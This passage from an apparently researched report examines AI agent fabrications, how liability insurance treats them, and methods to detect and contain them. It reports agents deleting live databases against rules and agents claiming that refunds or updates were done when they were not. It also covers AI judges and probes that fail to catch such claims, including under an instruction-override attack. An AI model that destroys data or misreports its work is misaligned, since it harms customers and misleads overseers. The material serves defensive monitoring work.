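Rare disasters distort the average in a similar way. If the airline's agent also has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of causing a C$50 million loss, perhaps by deleting its bookings, the expected loss rises by C$50,000 a month. There is an 89% chance of no such loss in ten years, in which case the airline's records would suggest a monthly average of C$130,000 when the true figure is C$180,000. Neither average shows whether the airline could survive a C$50 million loss.

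Insurance normally solves this problem by pooling risk. If an insurer covers 1,000 such airlines and their faulty updates happen independently, about ten of them will lose C$13 million in any given month, and the insurer can cover those losses with premiums from all 1,000. But if they all rent the same model and the provider's update causes the fault, the insurer pays nothing for years and then owes C$13 billion at once.

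*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests this case against the usual conditions for insurance. The failure of a shared model is random, and insurers can partly estimate its likelihood from providers' published accounts of past failures. But the losses are not independent, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover them all. An insurer can limit the problem by capping its total payout or by covering companies that use different models.

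*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, produced the report with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. Rosanes points out that the figure is a scenario, not a forecast. AIUC also benefits if companies worry about such events.

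### Which policy might respond?

Most companies already have several kinds of liability insurance, which insurers wrote with other risks in mind:

| Policy | What it usually covers | An AI error it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some other harms such as defamation | A chatbot falsely calls a competitor a fraud |
| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Financial loss from a careless mistake in a professional service | A consultant's report relies on invented research |
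| Technology errors and omissions | Financial loss from a faulty technology product or service | A software company's agent deletes a client's records |
| Cyber | Security incidents and data breaches | An employee follows an agent's bad advice and exposes customer data |

An invented refund window doesn't fit well in any row. It causes no injury or property damage, so general liability insurance would probably not pay. Cyber insurance usually wouldn't pay either, because nobody broke in and no data leaked, as Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* explains. Professional liability insurance is the closest match, but a shop may not have it, and an insurer could argue that answering questions about returns is not a professional service.

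Insurers call this uncertainty "silent AI", meaning that a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. According to AIUC's report, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in such policies. This can help the customer. Insurance Times quotes an industry expert who is certain that the usual definition of a computer system in cyber policies includes generative AI. That definition could help after a deletion like the one at PocketOS if the policy also covers accidental system failures, but it doesn't make an AI's false statement a security incident.

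Even a policy that covers the error may not pay for small losses. Liability insurance generally pays what a company legally owes, and many policies do not reimburse a company that pays customers without the insurer's consent. The Toronto car dealership that honoured its chatbot's offer might therefore have had to cover the cost itself. Some countries do not allow companies to insure against regulatory fines, though policies can more often cover legal fees, according to Ropes & Gray.

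How a policy treats repeated errors can determine how much the insurer pays. Suppose the shop with 300 misled customers must pay the first €10,000 of each claim itself (the deductible). If the insurer treats every €200 refund as a separate claim, it pays nothing. If the policy has an aggregation clause, which combines claims with the same cause, the refunds become one claim for €60,000 and the insurer pays €50,000. In a larger case, the same clause could leave the shop worse off, because the maximum payout for a single claim would apply to all the customers together. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect insurers to strengthen these clauses because one flaw in a popular AI system could cause many claims at once.

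### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers have begun to end the silence, mostly by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy terms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

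- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from policies for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, such as text or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes a support agent. Speakers quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* pointed out that the definition doesn't distinguish between a company's own AI tools and a service it buys from someone else.

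The exclusions apply to any loss "arising out of" generative AI, and American courts usually interpret that phrase broadly. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who uses AI only for one estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributes to an accident.

The ISO forms change little for a shop worried about invented refund terms, because general liability insurance already hardly covered such losses. They matter more to a company whose agent defames someone, or to the hardware shop whose assistant invents unsafe wiring instructions.

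An exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley could cost policyholders more. Berkley wrote it for errors and omissions policies, among others, and it removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It also applies if a company fails to notice that material from someone else was made with AI. A consulting firm with this clause could be uninsured for a citation that a subcontractor's chatbot invented.

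It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had asked regulators to let them use ISO's exclusion forms or their own versions. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched the state filings up to 31 July and found 4,078 records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them in force.

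Despite the headline, these are records of filings, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, and it might then add the form to thousands of policies or to none. Ropes & Gray note that several insurers say they have no current plans to use the forms they filed. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. But a filing lets an insurer add the exclusion when a customer renews, so a company covered this year should check again next year.

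Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there had been no major test case on these exclusions. She expects the first disputes to be over professional liability policies and policies that protect directors. She also thinks some insurers will hold back from adding the exclusions, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to companies that use AI everywhere.

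### Cover made for AI

A few insurers now sell policies for the risks that others exclude. Armilla launched one in 2025 that requires regular assessments of the customer's model, and Testudo followed in January 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers aiSure, which pays if an AI system performs worse than promised. Others, including CFC and AXA XL, have added AI terms to their existing policies.

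Testudo's policy seems the closest match for the refund problem. It covers a third party's financial loss from misstatements in AI output, and Testudo names companies with customer service chatbots among its intended buyers. It does not cover the vendors that build or customise those chatbots. Before the launch, Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. Widespread adoption would help Testudo sell its alternative, but Lam's answer seven months after the forms took effect does not support the prediction.

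The market for AI insurance is still small. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, says most companies have not bought an AI policy (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Trades Coverage found no standalone product for contractors from a state-licensed insurer. Ropes & Gray says specialist insurers at Lloyd's of London often still refuse to cover language models because they consider the models too unpredictable.

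Such a policy would not save the airline money on routine errors, because an insurer that expected to pay C$130,000 every month would charge at least that much, plus its own costs and profit. The airline would do better to pay for routine errors itself and insure against a month with C$13 million in losses. But insurers find losses that large the hardest to price, because few have happened and several customers could suffer them at the same time.

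### What an insurer asks

Insurers don't have a long history of claims to go on, so they have to judge each agent by what it can do. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an insurer should ask what authority the company has given the agent, which systems the agent can change and whose approval it needs first. An assistant that drafts replies for an employee would cost less to insure than one that issues refunds, even if both use the same model.

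The amount of use matters too. AIUC's report multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by usage, which an insurer could measure from the number of requests sent to the model. A company that occasionally summarises documents would then no longer subsidise one with thousands of customer conversations a day. The report recommends estimating the probability from simulations of the customer's own system, because two agents built on one model can fail in very different ways. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour and the customers it deals with. Industry-wide averages would hide these differences and soon be out of date.

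Some insurers also want a list of every use of AI and an account of how the company supervises it. Ropes & Gray warn that these disclosures can be a condition of cover as well as a factor in the price. A shop that forgot to mention its refund assistant could have its claim refused, even after years of paying premiums. Other insurers cover AI losses but set a lower limit for them than for the rest of the policy, so a company with €5 million of cover might have far less for losses caused by its agent.

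Proving what happened can be difficult even for a company with the right policy. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, discusses an OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta employee's inbox. Li notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and might not behave the same way twice. An insurer that can't establish the cause of a loss will struggle to decide which policy covers it and what to charge the next customer.

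## How can a fabricated output be detected before anyone acts on it?

To prevent a loss, a company has to catch a fabrication before a customer, an employee or another program acts on it. Few companies can afford to have people read everything an agent writes, so they need software to flag suspicious runs. That software can compare an answer with the run's trace, source documents, or the model's other answers and internal activity. It can also use a second model to judge the answer.

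### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a month and 2% of them contain a fabrication. A detector catches 90% of the fabrications, but it also flags 5% of the clean runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. Clean runs outnumber fabricated ones by 49 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate on clean runs produces most of the flags. Catching every fabrication would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%.

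The detector is still useful if someone reviews what it flags. A reviewer would read less than 7% of the runs and find 90% of the fabrications. About one in 470 of the unread runs would contain a fabrication, compared with one in 50 of all runs. But if the company automatically blocked every flagged answer, it would withhold 490 good answers to stop 180 bad ones.

The result also depends on how common fabrications are. Researchers often build tests in which half of the examples contain an error. On such a test, 95% of this detector's flags would be correct, but the share would be lower at work, where fabrications are less common.

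### Checking an answer against the trace

When an agent reports that it issued a refund, software can look in the trace to see whether the refund request ran. Gurram scored the experiments with altered tool calls using a thorough version of this check, called a validator. It works out from the user's request what a correct run must contain, and then checks four things:

- Tools: the agent ran every tool that the task requires, in the right order where order matters.
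- Parameters: the calls that ran used the right values, such as the right patient number.
- State: if the task changes records, the agent made exactly the changes requested.
- Answer: the answer contains every required value, and the correct tool results support each date, price or other value in it.

A run passes only if it meets all four conditions. For example, if a shop's agent looks up the wrong customer's order and reports its price accurately, the answer matches what the tool returned, but the run fails the condition on parameters.

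Simpler scoring can miss such errors. One common method compares the words of an answer with a stored reference text. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 63.4% of 306 tasks by that method, but on 5.6% by the validator. The model had rarely run a tool, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to match the reference.

Human reviewers made similar mistakes. A majority of the three annotators disagreed with the validator on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram checked these 18 against the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators had received only a description of each task, without the correct data, so a company that asks employees to review an agent's answers should also give them the tool results.

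The validator is hard to use on live conversations because it has to know the correct result. Gurram could calculate that result because the requests followed 38 templates and most of the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call. Real customers' requests don't follow templates. A company could more easily use a validator to test an agent before release, though it should also check that the test's expected answers are right. In Gurram's benchmark, the sequence of calls stored as correct contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

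Gurram also tested a simpler monitor that doesn't require the right answer. It withheld the agent's answer after a second failed tool call, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Withholding a third of the answers at random would also have removed many wrong ones, reducing the share to 37.1%. When Gurram scored 475 of the tasks with the validator, the monitor's small advantage disappeared. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent got 100 of those wrong when it ran without the monitor. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The rule about numbers did particularly badly, partly because it mistook list numbering and pieces of dates for unsupported figures.

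### Tool receipts

The harness runs the tools, so it can keep a record that the model cannot change. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the harness create a signed receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, important facts such as names or prices, and digital fingerprints of the request and the reply. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key.

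The harness gives the model the tool's reply and the receipt's number. The prompt instructs the model to label each claim in its answer, for example as a direct tool result or an inference, and to cite the supporting receipt. Software then looks up the receipt. If the agent reports five emails from Alice and the receipt shows three, the software flags the claim. It also flags any claim that cites a nonexistent receipt.

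Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted exchanges in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool result | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

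The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean exchanges. But the six errors were equally common, so the rates in the table imply an overall rate of about 87%. If 2% of an agent's runs contained fabrications, a little under a third of the flagged runs would contain one, at either detection rate.

Receipts can show only that an answer agrees with what a tool returned. If the shop's database contains an old refund policy, an answer that quotes it will still match the receipt. A receipt for the wrong customer's order is also valid, and nothing in the system compares it with the customer's request. Gurram's altered tool calls would probably pass for this reason. Basu also acknowledges that receipts may miss a misleading paraphrase or a bad conclusion drawn from correct data.

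The check depends partly on the model labelling its claims correctly. Between 8% and 15% of responses lacked the requested labels, depending on the model, and the system treated all their claims as unsupported. A model can also label a guess as a tool result. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, since Basu created the fake tool calls by inserting receipt numbers that did not exist. The software has less to look up when an agent only writes "Your refund is on its way."

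### Making the model declare a failed lookup

Sethi and colleagues used a simpler method for cases in which a tool runs but returns nothing usable. They instructed the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a separate line before its answer. They told it to choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, and listed examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder and unreadable text.

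With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87%. Responses to 92 of the 688 questions improved, and one got worse.

Telling the model to verify the tool's reply, without the status line, helped less. The dishonest rate was 6.54% when the researchers added this instruction to the original prompt, and 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value. Sethi and colleagues think this is because a model told only to verify the reply must still give an answer when it finds a problem, whereas the status line gives it something else it is allowed to write.

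That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The instruction with the status line also lists kinds of failure, and the list closely matches the failures in the test. A model that has just read that a redacted placeholder is not a usable value might do better for that reason alone. Testing the list without the status line would help separate the two effects.

A bigger gap is that every lookup in the experiment failed. A model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score, so the results can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good value. A company would need to test the instruction on working lookups before using it with customers.

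Software can easily read the status line. Responses marked FAILED were honest more than 99.6% of the time. When the model omitted the line, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases, so the harness should hold back responses with no status as well as those marked FAILED. Some responses correctly declared a failure but then gave a false reason for it, so the line doesn't guarantee that the text below it is true.

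The instruction also worked less well with the prompts of popular agent frameworks. The dishonest rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt. With CrewAI's prompt, it fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the simulated systems that the researchers held out for the final test.

Sethi and colleagues suggest having software turn unsignalled failures into explicit errors before the model sees them, but they have not tested this. Gemini 2.5 Flash never fabricated after an explicit error in their main experiment, so the approach could work well for "[REDACTED]" or an empty field. It would be harder to apply to an outdated balance, because it looks like a current one.

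### Looking up citations

A citation is easier to check than most claims because public databases list real publications. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that searches CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and returns a result within seconds. A similar tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 citations confirmed as fabricated, all from papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Most of the fakes had plausible titles but authors who matched no real paper. The test included no genuine citations, so it doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly flag a real one.

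*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) also measured false alarms. The table shows some of its results on 1,119 references. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are fabricated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a scientific conference.

| Method | Fabrications caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
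|---|---|---|---|
| Checking only whether the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) works | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without searching | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without searching | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 without searching | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| A rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

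Checking the DOI misses most fakes, partly because a fake reference can carry the DOI of a real but different paper. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases did not make its flags more reliable. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or if its details contradict a record, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person.

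The combination in the last row did much better, but the researchers treat its score as an upper limit because they developed its first-stage tool alongside the test. The test also includes real papers cited with the wrong conference or authors. If flags on some of these are counted as false alarms rather than detected fabrications, the rule-based tool alone does better than the combination.

Models that rely on memory can also misclassify new papers as fake. When Kim and colleagues tested references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. This would be a serious problem for a law firm, whose most useful citations are often recent.

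Other studies confirm that a failed search does not prove that a citation is fabricated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a second check with web search found that 8 of 75 citations classified as hallucinated were real. Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) and found that they also had difficulty handling incomplete references and extracting references correctly from a document.

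### Checking whether a source supports a claim

To find out whether a real source supports a claim, software has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

One simple method measures how similar each claim is in meaning to its source and flags claims that fall below a threshold. In Basu's experiment, this caught 52% of the planted errors but also flagged 18% of the clean exchanges, because it often treated a correct paraphrase as a mismatch. It can also miss a false claim that closely resembles the source. "You can return the coat within 60 days" is very similar to "Customers can return items within 30 days", but the time limit, which is what matters to the customer, is different.

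For facts like this, an exact comparison would work better. A shop has only one refund window, so a program could look for any number of days in the agent's reply and compare it with the current policy. The shop would have to write such a rule for each important term, and the rule would miss a promise phrased in an unexpected way, such as "until Christmas".

A language model can compare text whose wording varies more. Qiu and colleagues tested models on short factual texts, half of which contained planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in English, at 84.87%, with "uncertain" answers earning half a point. Web search results improved the average performance of five Qwen3 models, generally by more than letting them reason at length did. The gains depended on whether the search found relevant text and the model could use it. Checking a refund claim should be easier, since the shop can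 supply the right page.

### Asking the same question several times

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. Their method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers spread across the groups:

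semantic entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an agent answers a question about refunds ten times. If it says "30 days" every time in different words, all ten answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero. If it says "60 days" four times, "30 days" three times and "90 days" three times, the entropy is 1.09 with natural logarithms, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. Grouping by meaning matters because the ten versions of "30 days" would otherwise look like ten different answers.

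*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the model's confidence in individual words. But Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If a model always outputs "60 days" because that is a common refund window, the semantic entropy will be zero even if the answer is wrong.

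Repetition also takes time and money. In Basu's comparison, a simpler version that queried the model twice and flagged any differences caught 45% of errors, raised false alarms on 12% of clean exchanges, and added three to five seconds to each response. For an agent that takes actions, the harness can have the model generate the next tool call several times and compare the versions before running one, so that an action such as a refund happens only once.

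### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany errors. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) collected training examples for tool calls by having models write calls whose correct versions were known, saving the numbers from the model's final layer, and labelling each call right or wrong.

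Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong call a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested 18 models with publicly available weights on 750 tool-calling tasks each. After they excluded models that made too many errors, the probes for most of the rest scored above 0.80. The probes worked better on larger models, and better in the middle and later layers than in the final one. They could detect a plausible but wrong value, such as another customer's number, which a format check would accept. For many models, probes trained on some kinds of error still scored above 0.75 on other kinds, which suggests they had learned something general about incorrect calls.

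Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) report less encouraging results in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* They tested three small models on multi-step office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. In ordinary runs, the probes scored between 0.62 and 0.70. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about each token as it wrote a tool call, scored between 0.72 and 0.80. Agreement between repeated answers scored between 0.65 and 0.70. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

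Under one kind of attack, which tried to override the system's instructions, the probe for the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 0.43, worse than guessing. Token uncertainty still scored 0.76 on the same runs.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Yeats and colleagues read the model's activity from several layers after it had written the call, on short, clearly defined tasks. Bhandari and Lingthep read it from only the final layer just before the call, during longer tasks.

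Even an AUROC of 0.80 is too low for most monitoring. If the risk scores of correct and wrong calls followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag about 54% of correct calls to catch 90% of wrong ones. The detector in the 10,000-run example would need an AUROC of about 0.98.

Many companies can't run probes themselves because they rent models from providers that don't give them access to the models' internal activity. The provider would have to run the probe for them.

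### Asking another model to judge

A second language model can read an answer, or the full record of an agent's steps, and judge whether it is correct. This method needs little preparation and works on almost any task, but plausible text that could fool a customer can also fool the second model.

Gurram also had three AI judges score the pairs of runs with and without an altered tool call. By majority verdict, the judges marked 67.2% of the unaltered runs and 69.7% of the altered ones as wrong, an increase of only 2.5 percentage points, whereas the validator had found an increase of 22.0 points. The judges were strict, but they barely detected the difference between altered and unaltered runs.

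This was partly because the judges, like the human annotators, compared each answer with a description of the task that did not contain the correct value. The wording of the judges' instructions also mattered. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Giving judges more information doesn't always help them detect a fabricated output. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer service agents that claimed to have completed a task when the database showed that they had not. The agents ran on eight models or model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. No combination of five judges and five prompts scored above an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judges had the full task specification.

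The judges gave too much weight to confident endings. Three rated runs that ended with phrases like "has been successfully updated" as much more likely to be complete than runs that ended by admitting failure, whatever had actually happened. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

A simple classifier trained on words and word pairs had an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the paper's figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false claims, compared with about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge flagging 10% of runs could have found only about 22% of the false claims in its test. AUROC doesn't depend on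 how common false claims are, so it is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the classifier.

Half of the classifier's flags were false at that setting. Its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases, for both the classifier and the judges.

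In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.483 when judging similar customer service tasks. Whether the agent succeeded depended on the final state of the database, which the transcript did not show. A judge that could query the database would probably have an easier job. If an agent claimed that a refund went out, a program could check the payment system without needing a judge.

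### Finding the first false step

To repair an agent, a company also needs to know where a run went wrong. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models to find the first false step in their collection of agent runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the standard prompt, finding it in 41.1% of the runs with an error, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest to find. The five proprietary models found an average of 11.6% of them, and the best of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 19.4%.

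Longer runs made the task harder. GPT-5 located 40.3% of the errors in runs of up to five steps and 23.9% in runs of 11 or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary runs, because the collection leaves out the easiest cases.

In a benchmark from November 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested how well newer models could detect whether an agent run contained an error. Half of the runs contained a planted error, so a detector that gave every run the same verdict would score 50%. GPT-5.4 had the best score in English, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best in Chinese, at 64.55%. GPT-5.4 scored only 50.45% in Chinese, hardly better than guessing. If 2% of runs contained a fabrication, and a detector caught 72% of those but wrongly flagged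 28% of clean runs, only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

Qiu and colleagues trained two smaller models specifically for the task, using 5,000 pairs of examples from their own collection. The models improved on new examples from that collection but got worse on agent runs from other collections. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or other models from autumn 2026, which may be better judges.

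### Combining detectors

A company can use a second detector to reduce the false alarms from the first. Suppose it sends the 670 flagged runs from the earlier example to another detector that also catches 90% of fabrications and flags 5% of clean runs. If the two detectors make independent mistakes, the second will also flag 162 of the 180 fabrications and only about 25 of the 490 false alarms. About 87% of the remaining flags will then be correct, but the company will miss 38 fabrications instead of 20.

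Two detectors that look at the same text will probably share many of their mistakes, so combining them would help less than if their mistakes were independent. When Advani combined the word-based classifier with an AI judge, the AUROC rose only from 0.834 to 0.855. A check of the payment records and a judge that reads the conversation use different evidence. The check can show that a refund never happened, and the judge might flag a promise that the shop never authorised, which would not appear in the payment system.

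## How can the damage from undetected errors be limited?

Even with two detectors, a company will miss some fabrications. Containment means limiting the harm from errors that nobody catches in time. Many such measures work even when nobody knows the agent is wrong. For example, a payment system that rejects refunds above €100 will stop a €400 refund whether the agent invented a manager's approval or misread the price.

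The most detailed official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends building limits into the software instead of relying on the agent's prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the company should remove the agent's access to it. PocketOS's written ban on destructive commands did not stop its agent from running one.

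Limits of this kind work by making harmful actions impossible, as when an agent has no means of deleting a database. It is much less clear how much money they save, because IMDA's case studies are companies' own descriptions of what they did and rarely show what would have happened without the limits.

### From the question to the payment

Suppose the customer asks on day 40 about a refund for her €200 coat. The refund window is 30 days, but the agent is about to tell her it is 60.

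The shop can write an approved text for each common policy question and have the model choose which one applies. The harness then inserts that text word for word. The model can't change 30 days to 60 because it never writes the number. It could still choose the text for the wrong product, or add a false sentence of its own unless the harness blocks additions. Customers get stiffer answers, and the agent can't help with questions that no text covers.

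If an approved text is wrong, every customer who asks gets the same wrong answer. In its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives the example of a refund agent and says the shop has to consider customers' legal rights, for instance when goods are faulty, as well as its own terms. Somebody also has to remove old texts. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, found that the agent made mistakes when its files included expired documents. IMDA reports that the company labelled the documents by version and expiry date so that software could select the current ones, but the case study gives no error rates from before and after the change.

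Next, the agent looks up the order. The shop can restrict it to reading the logged-in customer's orders. If the agent then invents an order number, the lookup fails instead of returning another customer's order. The database should return an explicit error, not an empty result, so that the agent is less likely to make up the details. However, the restriction also prevents the agent from helping someone return a present that another person bought.

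An ordinary program can then decide whether the coat qualifies by counting the days since delivery. If the payment system runs this check itself, the agent's mistaken 60-day window can't lead to a payment. The check doesn't stop the agent from promising the customer a refund, though. It will also reject some valid claims, such as one for a coat with a faulty zip, and a person has to handle those.

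The payment system should also cap each refund at what the customer paid, minus anything the shop has already refunded. Even without a rule, a human assistant would probably notice a request to refund the same coat twice. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, points out in its post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack this kind of tacit knowledge.

A cap on single payments does not stop many ordinary-looking mistakes from adding up to a large loss. The 300 refunds in the earlier example were only €200 each but came to €60,000. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce such losses. If the shop normally refunds about €2,000 a day and sets the limit at €3,000, a fault that nobody notices for two days can cost at most €6,000, and reaching the limit would alert the staff. In January, when people return their Christmas presents, the same limit would delay genuine refunds until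 someone raised it.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a similar limit for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at the base salaries plus a margin. The system blocks any transfer above the cap, according to IMDA. An error smaller than the margin could still get through.

Finally, the shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it. The delay helps only if the shop uses it to check for errors. A program could compare the day's refunds with the order records overnight. A message naming the item and the amount might also lead the customer to notice that the agent had picked the wrong order, though she has little reason to object if she is about to receive €200 she isn't owed. Everyone would wait an extra day for their money. Delaying deletions is usually less annoying, because the software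 can hide a record at once and erase it permanently a week later.

### Test systems, backups and gradual releases

A refund agent should not be able to delete the order database, but the agents that write and maintain the shop's software may need broader access. They should work on a separate copy of the database. After the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's live data, Masad announced that the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but the token its agent found also worked on live data. Test and live systems therefore need separate credentials, which creates extra work for engineers whenever they move a change from one to the other.

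Backups protect against deletions that other safeguards fail to prevent, provided that the agent's credentials can't delete the backups too. The company should also practise restoring them. If Lemkin and Crane had done this recently, they would have known whether they could recover their data. If the shop backs up its data every night, it can still lose up to a day of orders, and no backup can recall a payment or an email.

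A gradual release limits errors that affect many customers in the same way. In the insurance example, a faulty update gave all 100,000 of an airline's monthly customers the same invented rule, at a cost of C$13 million. Suppose the airline had tried the update on 5% of conversations for the first week, or about 1,250 of them. With the same assumptions about reliance and loss, the fault would have cost

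1,250 × 0.20 × C$650 = C$162,500

if the airline had noticed it by the end of that week. If nobody was checking those conversations, the trial would only have postponed the larger loss. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, took this approach with AI coding assistants. It first released them only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, IMDA reports. That is a sensible precaution, but the account doesn't show how many errors it prevented.

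### An honest way to say no

Each of these limits adds situations where the agent can't do what the customer wants. If its instructions also forbid it to say so, the limits could make fabrication more likely. The agent therefore needs a truthful reply that its rules always allow, such as "I can't approve this refund, but I can pass it to a colleague."

Giving models a permitted way to report a problem has better experimental support than most measures. In experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues and by Sethi and colleagues, models fabricated far less when they had this option.

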